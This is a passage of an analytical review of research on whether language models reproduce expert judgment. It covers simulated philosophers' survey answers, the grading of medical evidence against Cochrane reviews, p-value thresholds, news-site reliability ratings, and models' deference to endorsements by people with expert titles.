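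That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Each question has about 53 human answers on average, and fewer people answered both questions in a typical pair. With 50 people, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.14, so even a perfect simulation would score well below 1. Comparing one half of the human sample with the other would show how high a score is possible, but Shi and Haupt do not report this. The low scores show that the models' web of beliefs differs from the measured one, but not how much of the difference comes from model error rather than sampling noise.

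### Physicists and philosophers on whether electrons exist

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about a narrower dispute. Scientific realists think that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can perceive, such as electrons. Instrumentalists think that theories are tools for prediction and don't reveal what the world is really like. Henne and colleagues had asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate 30 statements about this dispute from 0 ("This sounds completely wrong to me") to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5-turbo impersonate each of the 535 people and rate all 30 statements in a single reply.

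The prompts for physicists included their field, their years of research and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. The prompts for philosophers instead included their stated position in the realism debate. The table shows the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| | Physicists | Philosophers of science |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between human and simulated means | 8.4 | 8.9 |
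| How much narrower the simulated answers were (standard deviation) | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| How much less realist the simulated people were | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| How much more coherent the simulated people were | 7.7 | 5.0 |

For physicists, the gap ranged from 0.3 points, on the statement that electrons exist, to 24.6, on whether general relativity is only a tool for prediction. Prompts that gave the philosophers' own views did not produce closer averages than prompts that gave the physicists' careers.

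Pizzochero and Dellaferrera call the two populations' views very similar on average, and note that the simulation correctly made physicists more realist than philosophers. But real physicists were only 4.3 points more realist than real philosophers, and the simulation's error was larger than that. The simulated physicists were about 3.4 points less realist than the real philosophers, so a researcher comparing those two groups would wrongly conclude that physicists are less realist than philosophers.

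Real people's ratings were either spread fairly evenly or piled up near one end of the scale, while the simulated ratings clustered around a middle value. Individual people and their simulated counterparts could also match poorly.

The finding on coherence needs care too. After reversing the instrumentalist statements, so that a high score always meant realism, the researchers calculated

coherence = 50 − standard deviation of one person's scores

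On this measure of coherence, a committed realist who gives 100 to every realist statement and 0 to every instrumentalist one scores the maximum of 50, and so does someone with no view who answers 50 to everything. A model that avoids the ends of the scale will therefore look coherent, so the paper's playful suggestion that machines may be better philosophers than humans has little support.

### Newer models

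GPT-3.5-turbo is now old, but the average gap has hardly changed in later models from the same company. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera repeated the test on physicists and found gaps of 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano, a small model. With a different questionnaire on scientific realism, the gap was 7.2 points.

More recent evidence comes from models' own answers when they are given little or no role to play. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models' answers varied less than those of 5,171 adults. On a broader survey with 119 possible positions, all eight models agreed about roughly half of them. Telling the models "You are a philosopher." had no effect on the first questionnaire and changed few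 positions on the second, mainly towards a spiritualist view of what exists. This suggests that a role label alone won't supply the missing range of views, but it doesn't show that newer models would fail Shi and Haupt's test, because eight models are not a simulated profession.

Models can also fail to reproduce disagreement by declining to take sides. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models' answers about court opinions and dissents with those of three human annotators. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the annotator took a side and the model answered "hard to say". In the simulations of philosophers, Mistral 7B was agnostic in 53.9% of its answers. Experts who have studied a dispute for years have often reached a view, though a reader could easily mistake a model's agnosticism for expert caution.

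### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest that simulated people could supplement human participants in surveys and sometimes replace them. Shi and Haupt consider this method, called silicon sampling, inadequate wherever a faithful picture of expert disagreement matters. Both studies found that simulated experts were too alike, so their results conflict less than their conclusions. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera give most weight to the average answer, which was fairly close to that of real experts, while Shi and Haupt focus on the spread of answers and the connections between them.

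The studies also differ in ways that make direct comparison risky. A model that answers 30 statements in one reply can keep its answers consistent, whereas Shi and Haupt's prompt presented one question at a time. The realism survey covers a single debate, while PhilPapers covers all of philosophy. The best way to settle the matter would be to run Shi and Haupt's tests on the realism data, which are public and have far more answers per question.

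Shi and Haupt's emphasis seems right for most uses of simulated experts. Someone who only wants to know whether physicists lean towards realism could tolerate an error of eight points, but predicting the objections to a claim requires the minority views, which are the first to disappear.

### Why models favour the typical answer

Script concordance tests reward always giving the most common answer, and so does counting matches with individual people. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove this in a few lines. If a share p(i) of people hold opinion i and the model gives that opinion with probability q(i), then

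chance of a match = sum over opinions of p(i) × q(i)

A model's average accuracy in predicting individuals' opinions can never exceed the share of people who hold the most common opinion, and the model reaches that limit by always giving that opinion. Li and colleagues compare the result to "Das Man", the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection.

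They tested GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models on two questions from a US election survey, using 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. Unlike Shi and Haupt, they read the models' probabilities for each answer, so the results don't depend on the randomness setting. On immigration, over 95% of people gave the same answer in about 30% of the human groups. The same was true of nearly all the groups simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. Some tiny human groups were unanimous by chance, so the real gap is probably larger.

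Li and colleagues argue that training a model to predict text creates this preference for the majority. The proof doesn't support that claim, because developers don't train models to maximize matches. In the first stage of training, the penalty for each prediction is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the text that followed. With a 60–40 split, the average penalty is lowest when the model also assigns 60% and 40%. If the training text reflects the real split, this stage should preserve disagreement.

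Later preference tuning is a more plausible cause. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* found that models tuned on human or AI preferences had less varied concepts than versions without that tuning in two areas, one of which was the colours people associate with words.

Shi and Haupt's own attempt at tuning shows how this could happen. They trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less. They built 3,434 pairs from the answers of 226 philosophers, each consisting of a real answer and its opposite. Suppose a share p of philosophers accept a view, the rest reject it, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two camps. If training ran until the DPO penalty was as low as possible, then

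new odds of "accept" = old odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Shi and Haupt set β to 0.1, so a 70–30 split would multiply the odds by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. Their short training run would not have gone nearly that far, but it would have pushed the model in the same direction.

The tuned model became more uniform. Its variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and it gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 15 questions. Shi and Haupt suggest that too little training data or overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples, could also explain this loss of variety. The overall mix of strong and weak correlations moved much closer to the human one, which they count as a gain in coherence. But the score for whether the right pairs of questions correlated rose only from 0.064 to 0.083.

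### Attempts to restore variety

In Kumagae and Kaneko's simulations of the US public, raising the temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, from 0.1 to 1.5 hardly changed how well the simulated people covered the real ones. Higher temperatures also produced more respondents who resembled nobody in the sample. Generating more simulated people improved coverage, but slowly. Even with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three open-weight models covered the sample worse than a second group of 100 humans would have.

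The Kempner Institute study found that unrelated, randomly shuffled prompts increased variety more than personas or temperature did, though no model reached human levels. Such prompts can make simulated philosophers differ, but there is no reason to expect them to differ in the same ways as real philosophers.

Li and colleagues propose "synthetic variation". To find out what men think about abortion, for example, a researcher would ask the model about many narrower groups of men and weight the answers by group size. This produces more varied answers, but partly because the models are inconsistent. When the prompt gave few personal details, GPT-4 mostly answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice, as about half of the survey's respondents did. When the prompt gave all four details, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger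 to the woman's life, which about 23% of respondents chose. Shi and Haupt's profiles were even more detailed, but their simulated philosophers were still too uniform.

Using several different models has had mixed results. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of AI agents generated ideas together. Mixing models from three companies increased the diversity of ideas by 34% and 15% in two kinds of group where some agents had more authority than others, but did not increase it in groups of equals. The benefit may be small for simulated experts, since models from different companies agreed on economics almost as often as models from the same company.

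Giving models documents to draw on is more promising. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that this made their output more diverse. It also found that newer models produce more diverse output than older ones, though still less diverse than the results of a web search. For a simulated philosopher, the documents could be papers from opposing camps, which would supply the minority's arguments as well as its conclusion. A researcher who only needs the balance of opinion could instead ask a model to estimate the split, since tuned models can sometimes describe a distribution that they fail to reproduce one answer at a time. The two studies of philosophers tried neither approach.

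More variety is not always an improvement, because tuning narrows a model's output partly by making it more accurate and less toxic, as *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out. The real philosophers' answers had a variance of 0.17 on arguments for theism and only 0.002 on whether other minds exist. Increasing disagreement equally on both questions would restore a real dispute about theism but also create a false one about other minds.

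## Weighing medical evidence as epidemiologists and systematic reviewers do

Medicine has written down more of its standards for weighing evidence than most fields have. Experts often apply these standards in systematic reviews, where they gather all the studies on a question that meet set criteria, assess the studies' flaws and, where possible, pool the results. Because reviewers publish their judgments and many of their reasons, researchers can check whether a language model weighs the same studies in the same way.

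### How reviewers grade a body of evidence

Cochrane, the organization behind the best-known systematic reviews, rates evidence with GRADE, which stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. A GRADE rating applies to one result, such as a vaccine's effect on cholera cases after two years, and to all the studies behind it. It has four levels:

- **High:** the true effect is very likely close to the estimate.
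- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may well be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is probably substantially different.

Randomized trials start at high, because random assignment makes the groups comparable. Observational studies start at low, so the infusion-pump report would begin there. Reviewers then take off one or two levels for serious problems in any of five domains:

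- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how the studies were run, such as many missing patients or staff who could predict the next patient's treatment.
- **Inconsistency:** results that differ by more than chance would explain.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** too little data to rule out importantly different effects.
- **Publication bias:** signs that unwelcome results never appeared in print.

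Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational studies, for instance when the effect is very large. Other fields have borrowed the scheme. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, adapted the five domains to comparisons between methods and rated the evidence for each comparison as low or very low.

A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines pooled two trials that compared two doses of the vaccine Shanchol with a placebo over two years. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the pooled analysis. The risk ratio was 0.24, meaning that vaccinated people had 76% fewer cases.

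| Trial | People | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya 2013 | 63,998 | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Qadri 2015 | 104,542 | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.74 |
| Pooled | 168,540 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.81 |

A reviewer could grade this result as follows:

1. Both studies are randomized trials, so the rating starts at high.
2. The review rated several other results for this vaccine high, which suggests that it found no serious flaws in how the trials were run. The rating stays at high.
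3. The trials agree that the vaccine works but not on how well, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The usual measure of inconsistency is I² = (Q − df) ÷ Q, where Q reflects how far apart the results are relative to their margins of error and df is the number of studies minus one. Here Q is 19.91, so I² is 18.91 ÷ 19.91, or 95%. The rating drops to moderate.
4. The trials gave the vaccine in question to people at risk of cholera and counted cases, so there is no serious indirectness.
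5. The pooled interval is wide, running from 19% to 84% fewer cases. But most of that width comes from the disagreement between the trials. If both were estimating a single effect, the interval would run only from 0.27 to 0.38. Taking off another level would count the same problem twice.
6. Two trials are too few for a statistical test of publication bias, and nothing else points to it.

The result is moderate, the same rating the review gave. A stricter reviewer might take off a level for imprecision and rate it low.

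Even experts fall well short of perfect agreement on such judgments. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites a test of a risk-of-bias tool that found low reliability between individual reviewers and even between the consensus ratings of different pairs. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians grading a model's answers agreed least on whether an answer applied the evidence properly (kappa of 0.48 to 0.69).

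### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

Polzak and colleagues built a benchmark called MedEvidence to test whether models draw the same conclusions as reviewers from the same studies. Three annotators turned statements from the abstracts of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, each asking how an outcome with one treatment compared with the outcome with another. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". For questions based on a pooled analysis, the annotators checked that studies carrying at least 75% of its weight reported usable numbers. The models received those studies as full texts where these were free to reuse and as abstracts otherwise.

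DeepSeek V3, the best of the 24 models, matched the review on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched it on 60.4%. All 24 models failed to match it on the same 53 questions. Models with medical training did no better than the general models they were built from, and reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

All the models did badly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they often confused with "no difference". To a reviewer these are very different conclusions, since "no difference" means the studies are good enough to show that the treatments perform about equally. One question asked whether daily testing of pupils exposed to Covid-19 led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because much of the test data for staff was missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full text of the trial but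 mentioned neither problem and answered "no difference". It also relied on a figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lack scientific scepticism towards low-quality findings, noting that accuracy fell as the reviewers' certainty fell. But questions whose correct answer is "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data" are mostly at the lower levels of certainty, so the drop may come from a general reluctance to give those answers rather than from misjudging particular studies. They also report that DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when every study on its own supported the review's answer and 41% when none did. DeepSeek V3 itself decided which studies supported the answer, so the gap partly reflects that it reads a study the same way alone and in a group.

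Some wrong answers were too cautious rather than too credulous. When two trials of surgical drainage seemed to conflict, DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and had no method for resolving the conflict, while the reviewers pooled the trials and found no difference.

In another condition, models were told that they were writing a Cochrane review, asked to summarize each study's design and given a table for grading the study. This helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 points. The condition was a poor test of whether models can follow GRADE, because most of the studies were randomized trials and the table, which ranked studies mainly by type, barely distinguished between them.

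The benchmark also lacks a human baseline showing how often a second team of reviewers, given the same material, would match the published conclusions. Only 114 of the 329 articles came with full texts, and abstracts seldom give enough detail to judge risk of bias. The 37% failure rate is therefore good evidence that these models could not replace a review team, but it does not show how far they fell short of an expert with the same documents.

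### Newer models and impossible treatments

None of the models in that study is newer than spring 2025. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on questions drawn from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts, without showing it the reviews or the studies. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly but rated the quality of the evidence correctly, on a five-level scale, only 38.8% of the time. It did much better on questions that the evidence answered "yes" than on those where the evidence was insufficient.

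The questions largely tested memory. GPT-5 correctly answered 59% of questions from the least-cited reviews and 79% of those from reviews with more than 100 citations. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the reference answers. In a manual check of 100, 86 were fully consistent with the source, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors may be GPT-4o's.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on altered medical evidence. They took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a poison such as mustard gas. They left everything else in the studies unchanged.

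When given no studies, the models were more likely to call the effect of an absurd treatment uncertain. When given the altered trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatment. Assigning them the role of an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. Telling them to be sceptical helped a little, but even then no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the problem but explained it away, in one model's case with the explanation that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

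This resembles the crossed sets described earlier, but the right verdict is less clear. None of GRADE's five domains covers whether a treatment is plausible, so a reviewer who followed only the written rules might also accept a well-run trial of SIM cards. A real reviewer would suspect fraud or a corrupted file. The models fail more in practised judgment than in knowledge of the handbook, although Mo and colleagues did not give the test to any human reviewers. They also point out that people usually want a model to stick to the documents it is given.

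### Reading evidence strength from a model's activations

A model might register that a claim is weakly supported without mentioning it. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for such a signal in 22 open-weight models. The study compiled 45,134 short clinical claims, of which 20,611 had a grade that could be converted to a four-level scale from high to very low. It used a linear probe, a simple statistical model that tries to predict a property from another model's internal activity:

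1. Give the language model a claim and record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of the claim. Call this list of numbers h.
2. Using 14,425 claims with known grades, learn a list of weights w(k) and a constant b(k) for each grade k. The language model itself doesn't change.
3. For a new claim, compute the probability of each grade:

p(k) = exp(w(k) · h + b(k)) ÷ sum over the four grades j of exp(w(j) · h + b(j))

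The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random claim with a given grade above a random claim without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. Averaged over the four grades, the median model reached 71.8%. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grades directly, their median accuracy was 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and their answers were almost uncorrelated with the assigned grades.

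The probe seems mostly to have picked up differences in vocabulary between claims with different grades, although the paper concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express. In the paper's own controls, a classifier that used only the words and word fragments in each claim reached 78.9%, and adding the language models' activations made it worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the best probe, which would be odd if the signal reflected medical understanding.

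The signal also did not generalize across grading frameworks. A probe trained on two frameworks and tested on a third scored 52.0%, about the same as guessing. This could mean the models have no general notion of evidence strength, or the frameworks may measure different things. For example, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, gives a service a D when it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit, and an I when the evidence is insufficient. The study converted both grades to "very low". That makes some sense if the grade measures support for the claim that the service works, but it treats good evidence against a service the same as a lack of evidence, much as the models in MedEvidence did.

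The grades also weaken the claim about stated answers. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database that scores the risk of bias in trials automatically. The study labelled the best-scoring band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the worst "very low". The models saw only the claim, without the trial behind it or any explanation of these bands. An epidemiologist couldn't identify a trial's band from a one-sentence finding either. The probe also had thousands of labelled examples, while the models had eight at most. Always answering "low" would have been right for 48.5% of the test claims, slightly more often than the median probe.

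Stated grades are sometimes useful. Wang and Chen had GPT-4o-mini rate the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 for recommendations backed by several randomized trials or meta-analyses and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. The order is right, but the range is far too narrow. Wording could also explain this result, because the association's guidelines use set phrases such as "is reasonable" to signal a recommendation's strength.

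### Breaking appraisal into checks

A system can ask many narrow questions about a study and combine the answers by rule, instead of asking for an overall grade. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that does this for published trials. It collects each paper with its registration, protocol and funding records. Language models then extract facts such as the planned sample size and the main outcome, and must link each fact that needs interpretation to a passage in the text or mark it as unavailable. The system uses these facts to score the paper on eight dimensions, including statistical power and selective reporting. It also checks for "deal-breakers", such as compromised randomization, and recommends including the paper as evidence, excluding it or having a person review it.

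For example, Kurate assessed SPRINT, an influential trial of blood-pressure targets. It found that the registration listed a planned enrolment of 9,250 and the paper reported 9,361 randomized patients, and it gave the trial full marks for power. It gave 0.67 out of 1 for causal identification because the paper did not fully explain blinding or whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment assignment. A human reviewer could look up each passage and disagree with a particular score, which is much harder with a single overall grade.

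Vowels and Cummins compared the extracted facts with expert labels. Kurate matched 221 of 242 labels for trial protocols and 294 of 370 for published results. The table reports agreement as AC1, which corrects for chance and is less distorted than kappa when one answer is much more common than the others.

| | Protocols | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Kurate | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Individual human expert | 0.89 | 0.89 |
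| Earlier automated system | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The comparison may favor Kurate, because the human and earlier automated figures are averages over both kinds of document and all 119 questions in the benchmark, while Kurate answered only 9 questions about protocols and 15 about results. More importantly, these figures measure success at finding facts, such as the justification for a trial's sample size. Nobody has yet compared Kurate's scores, grades or recommendations with experts' judgments, as Vowels and Cummins acknowledge.

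Those recommendations are strict. Kurate excluded 2,287 of 4,347 papers, including 72 of the 280 it had graded A. Only 4.3% of papers from before 2000 earned a C or better, compared with 71.0% of those from 2020 onwards. Better trials may explain some of the gap, but leading medical journals began to require advance registration only in 2005, so Kurate partly judges older trials by a rule that did not yet apply to them. An experienced reviewer might treat a missing registration differently for a 1995 trial than for a 2022 one.

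Other comparisons with human reviewers also suggest that models can be strict when they have a checklist. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on STROBE, a list of what an observational study should report. Junior reviewers tended to accept the authors' statements, while the senior reviewers and the models applied stricter standards. The models' strictness resembles expert behaviour, but a model could also mark an item as missing because it failed to recognize an unusual description. STROBE also covers reporting rather than risk of bias, and a clearly reported study can still have a fatal flaw. The environmental-health study described earlier did test risk-of-bias judgements, and found that GPT-5-mini matched the human consensus less often than two reviewers matched each other.

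A model may therefore check for missing data when a form includes a question about it, but ignore the same problem when asked only for a conclusion. Researchers could test this by having current models answer specific GRADE questions about each MedEvidence study before giving their verdict.

### The cliff at p = 0.05

Models learn some bad habits from medical research. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05, and many treat results on either side of that threshold as opposites. The American Statistical Association has warned against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

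In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether models make this mistake. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The models had to say whether a new patient would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover if given Drug A instead of Drug B, or whether this could not be determined. The researchers varied only the p-value and asked each version 100 times. The table shows how often seven of the models chose Drug A. For the last column, the prompt also included the association's six principles on p-values.

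| Model | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.051, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 | 31 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 | 99 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 | 93 | 43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The evidence for Drug A is almost the same in both cases. If nothing was known about the drugs beforehand, then

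probability that Drug A is better = 1 − p ÷ 2

which is 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051. McShane and colleagues therefore count Drug A as the right answer throughout. A cautious reader might prefer "cannot be determined", but could not reasonably switch from one answer to the other over a tenth of a percentage point.

That defence does not apply to another question. It described a study in which one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average and another 7.5, then asked for the most accurate summary. In a version that did not stress that the question was only about the people in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the correct answer, that the first group had lived longer, in all 100 trials when p was 0.049 and in none when p was 0.051. Most models did better when asked which drug they would advise doctors to prescribe, as human researchers had in earlier studies.

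Adding the association's principles generally didn't help and often made matters worse. McShane and colleagues suggest that the principles drew more attention to p-values and thresholds. Pasting a field's official guidance into the prompt may therefore not correct a simulated expert. The researchers ran these trials in August and September 2024 and later tested the reasoning model o3-mini, which showed the same sharp drop on the questions about prediction and prescribing. Newer models may not show it.

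DeepSeek V3 seems to have made a related mistake in MedEvidence. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group. The model concluded that the drug worked better than placebo, whereas the reviewers found no difference. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ.

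### Findings that grow in the summary

Reviewers check for indirectness by asking whether a result applies beyond the people studied, and summaries can remove the details they need to answer. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with the original texts and counted three kinds of change that broaden a claim: dropping a quantity or a reference to particular patients, moving a result from the past to the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this kind. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts did.

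| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Several newer models did worse than older ones. Setting the randomness to zero instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%, much more than any of the prompts did.

The measure is strict, since it counts "the drug reduces pain" as broader than "the drug reduced pain" even where the evidence supports both. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, but a reader who sees only the summary lacks the information to do so.

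Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) note in *Generics in science communication* that researchers, too, often make unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and that models frequently adopt this style. But the expert summaries in the earlier study, which came from a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles they described. The models therefore generalized as researchers often do, but in a setting where experts writing for other doctors were more careful.

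### Should a simulation copy the field's mistakes?

The applied researchers whose judgment a simulation might try to reproduce also treat p = 0.05 as a sharp cutoff. McShane and Gal found this in earlier surveys of researchers in medicine, epidemiology and other fields, and to a lesser degree among statisticians. Other misreadings of p-values are common. In a 2002 study, only six of 30 university statistics teachers recognized that six statements about a p-value were all false.

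Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* quotes the view that copying human errors is bad when accuracy is the goal. A hospital deciding which drug to buy should want a model that ignores the cliff at p = 0.05, but a researcher who wants to know how reviewers will receive a trial with p = 0.051 needs a model that reproduces it, because many of those reviewers will probably call the trial negative. The prompt "Answer as an epidemiologist" leaves unclear which the user wants. A prompt could specify the field's official standard or its usual practice, and an evaluation would need a different answer key for each.

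The models' drop in support for Drug A between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 may be too steep even as an imitation of practice. A panel in which some members treat the two values alike would not go from unanimous support to none. The earlier surveys don't show how much real researchers' support would change, because they used p-values further from 0.05, such as 0.025 and 0.075. McShane and colleagues added 0.049 and 0.051 only for the models, so measuring the models' fidelity on this point would require putting the same two values to a panel of epidemiologists.

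## Applying professional criteria to news sources and court cases

News raters and judges, like medical reviewers, must apply written standards to particular cases. To find out whether a language model applies the same standards, researchers need to know which features of a news site or court case change the model's verdict. Some studies have inferred this from the model's explanations, and others have tested it by changing one feature at a time.

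### Rating news sites

NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check employ people to rate the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's raters consider editorial standards, correction policies and transparency, among other things. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found that six models' ratings broadly agreed with those of both organizations. The researchers also had the models and a group of nonexperts follow the same procedure of selecting criteria, retrieving content and justifying a rating. The models' criteria differed consistently from the nonexperts'.

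An early draft, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail on three older models. The researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 text from the homepages of 2,302 news sites, without defining reliability. The models rejected 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They agreed with NewsGuard less often on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rejected 33% of those. MBFC had also rated 977 of the sites, and the models agreed with it on over 90% of those it rated as high or low credibility. In the middle category, GPT-4o mini rejected 75% of sites, Llama 66% and Gemini about half.

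A homepage seldom shows whether an outlet corrects its mistakes, so the models could not have applied much of NewsGuard's standard even if they had learned it. They may have succeeded at the extremes because reliable and unreliable sites usually sound different. They may also have relied on what they learned in training about the reputations of well-known outlets.

The errors had a political pattern. Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models in the draft rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The final paper also reports political asymmetries. A model could produce them by treating political leaning as a statistical clue. Suppose 60% of the right-leaning sites a model has read about are unreliable, compared with 20% of the left-leaning ones, and a homepage has headlines that are twice as likely to come from an unreliable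 site. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the site is unreliable = odds before seeing the headlines × 2

The odds that a site is unreliable are 1.5 × 2 = 3 (a 75% chance) if it leans right and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 (33%) if it leans left, so the same headlines lead to opposite conclusions. A model that worked this way could score well overall, but it would be rating sites by their politics instead of their editorial practices.

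### What keywords can show

Loru and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. They think models tend to confuse the form of language with reliability, and suggest that associations between words could influence the ratings. They are right to be tentative about this suggestion, because the draft's evidence for it came largely from keywords the models supplied themselves.

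In the draft, researchers asked each model for words that explained its rating and for words from the homepage that had been critical to it. The models gave terms such as "local news" and "neutral tone" for reliable sites, and "sensationalism", "conspiracy" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. But a model that had only recognized an outlet's name could have produced the same lists afterwards. A careful reader who had checked every story on a conspiracy site would probably mention "deep state" too, because the term appears so often there.

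The finding that right-leaning keywords belonged mostly to unreliable sites is even weaker. The researchers calculated each keyword's leaning by averaging the political labels the models gave to the sites it described. If the models rejected more right-leaning sites for any reason, the keywords for rejected sites would be classed as right-leaning.

The final paper compares the models' ratings with those of experts, but their criteria with those of nonexperts. Where the models' criteria differed from the nonexperts', they could have been closer to the experts' or further away. NewsGuard's own raters would have to follow the same procedure to settle this.

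Researchers could test directly whether a model applies NewsGuard's criteria by editing the homepages. They could replace a story spreading a "deep state" rumour with one debunking it, keeping the vocabulary nearly the same, or add a detailed corrections policy to a site with lurid headlines. A model that applied the criteria would respond to both changes.

### An expert's name on a wrong answer

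*Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tests another surface cue, the status of a person who endorses an answer, in the same way. The researchers gave 11 small open-weight models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared with no endorsement, with an endorsement of the right answer, and with an endorsement of a wrong one. The endorsements of a given answer differed only in the endorser's title, for instance first-year medical student or board-certified physician.

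The table shows how much each medical endorsement raised or lowered a model's accuracy, in percentage points. MedQA and MedMCQA are sets of medical exam questions.

| Endorser | Phi-4-Reasoning on MedQA, right answer endorsed | Phi-4-Reasoning on MedQA, wrong answer endorsed | Gemma 3 12B on MedMCQA, wrong answer endorsed | Phi-4 on MedMCQA, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −0.7 | −1.3 | −0.9 | +3.0 |
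| Third-year student | +4.6 | −3.0 | −7.2 | +3.1 |
| Chief resident | +14.7 | −9.7 | −8.1 | +5.0 |
| Board-certified physician | +28.6 | −37.9 | −26.8 | +10.7 |

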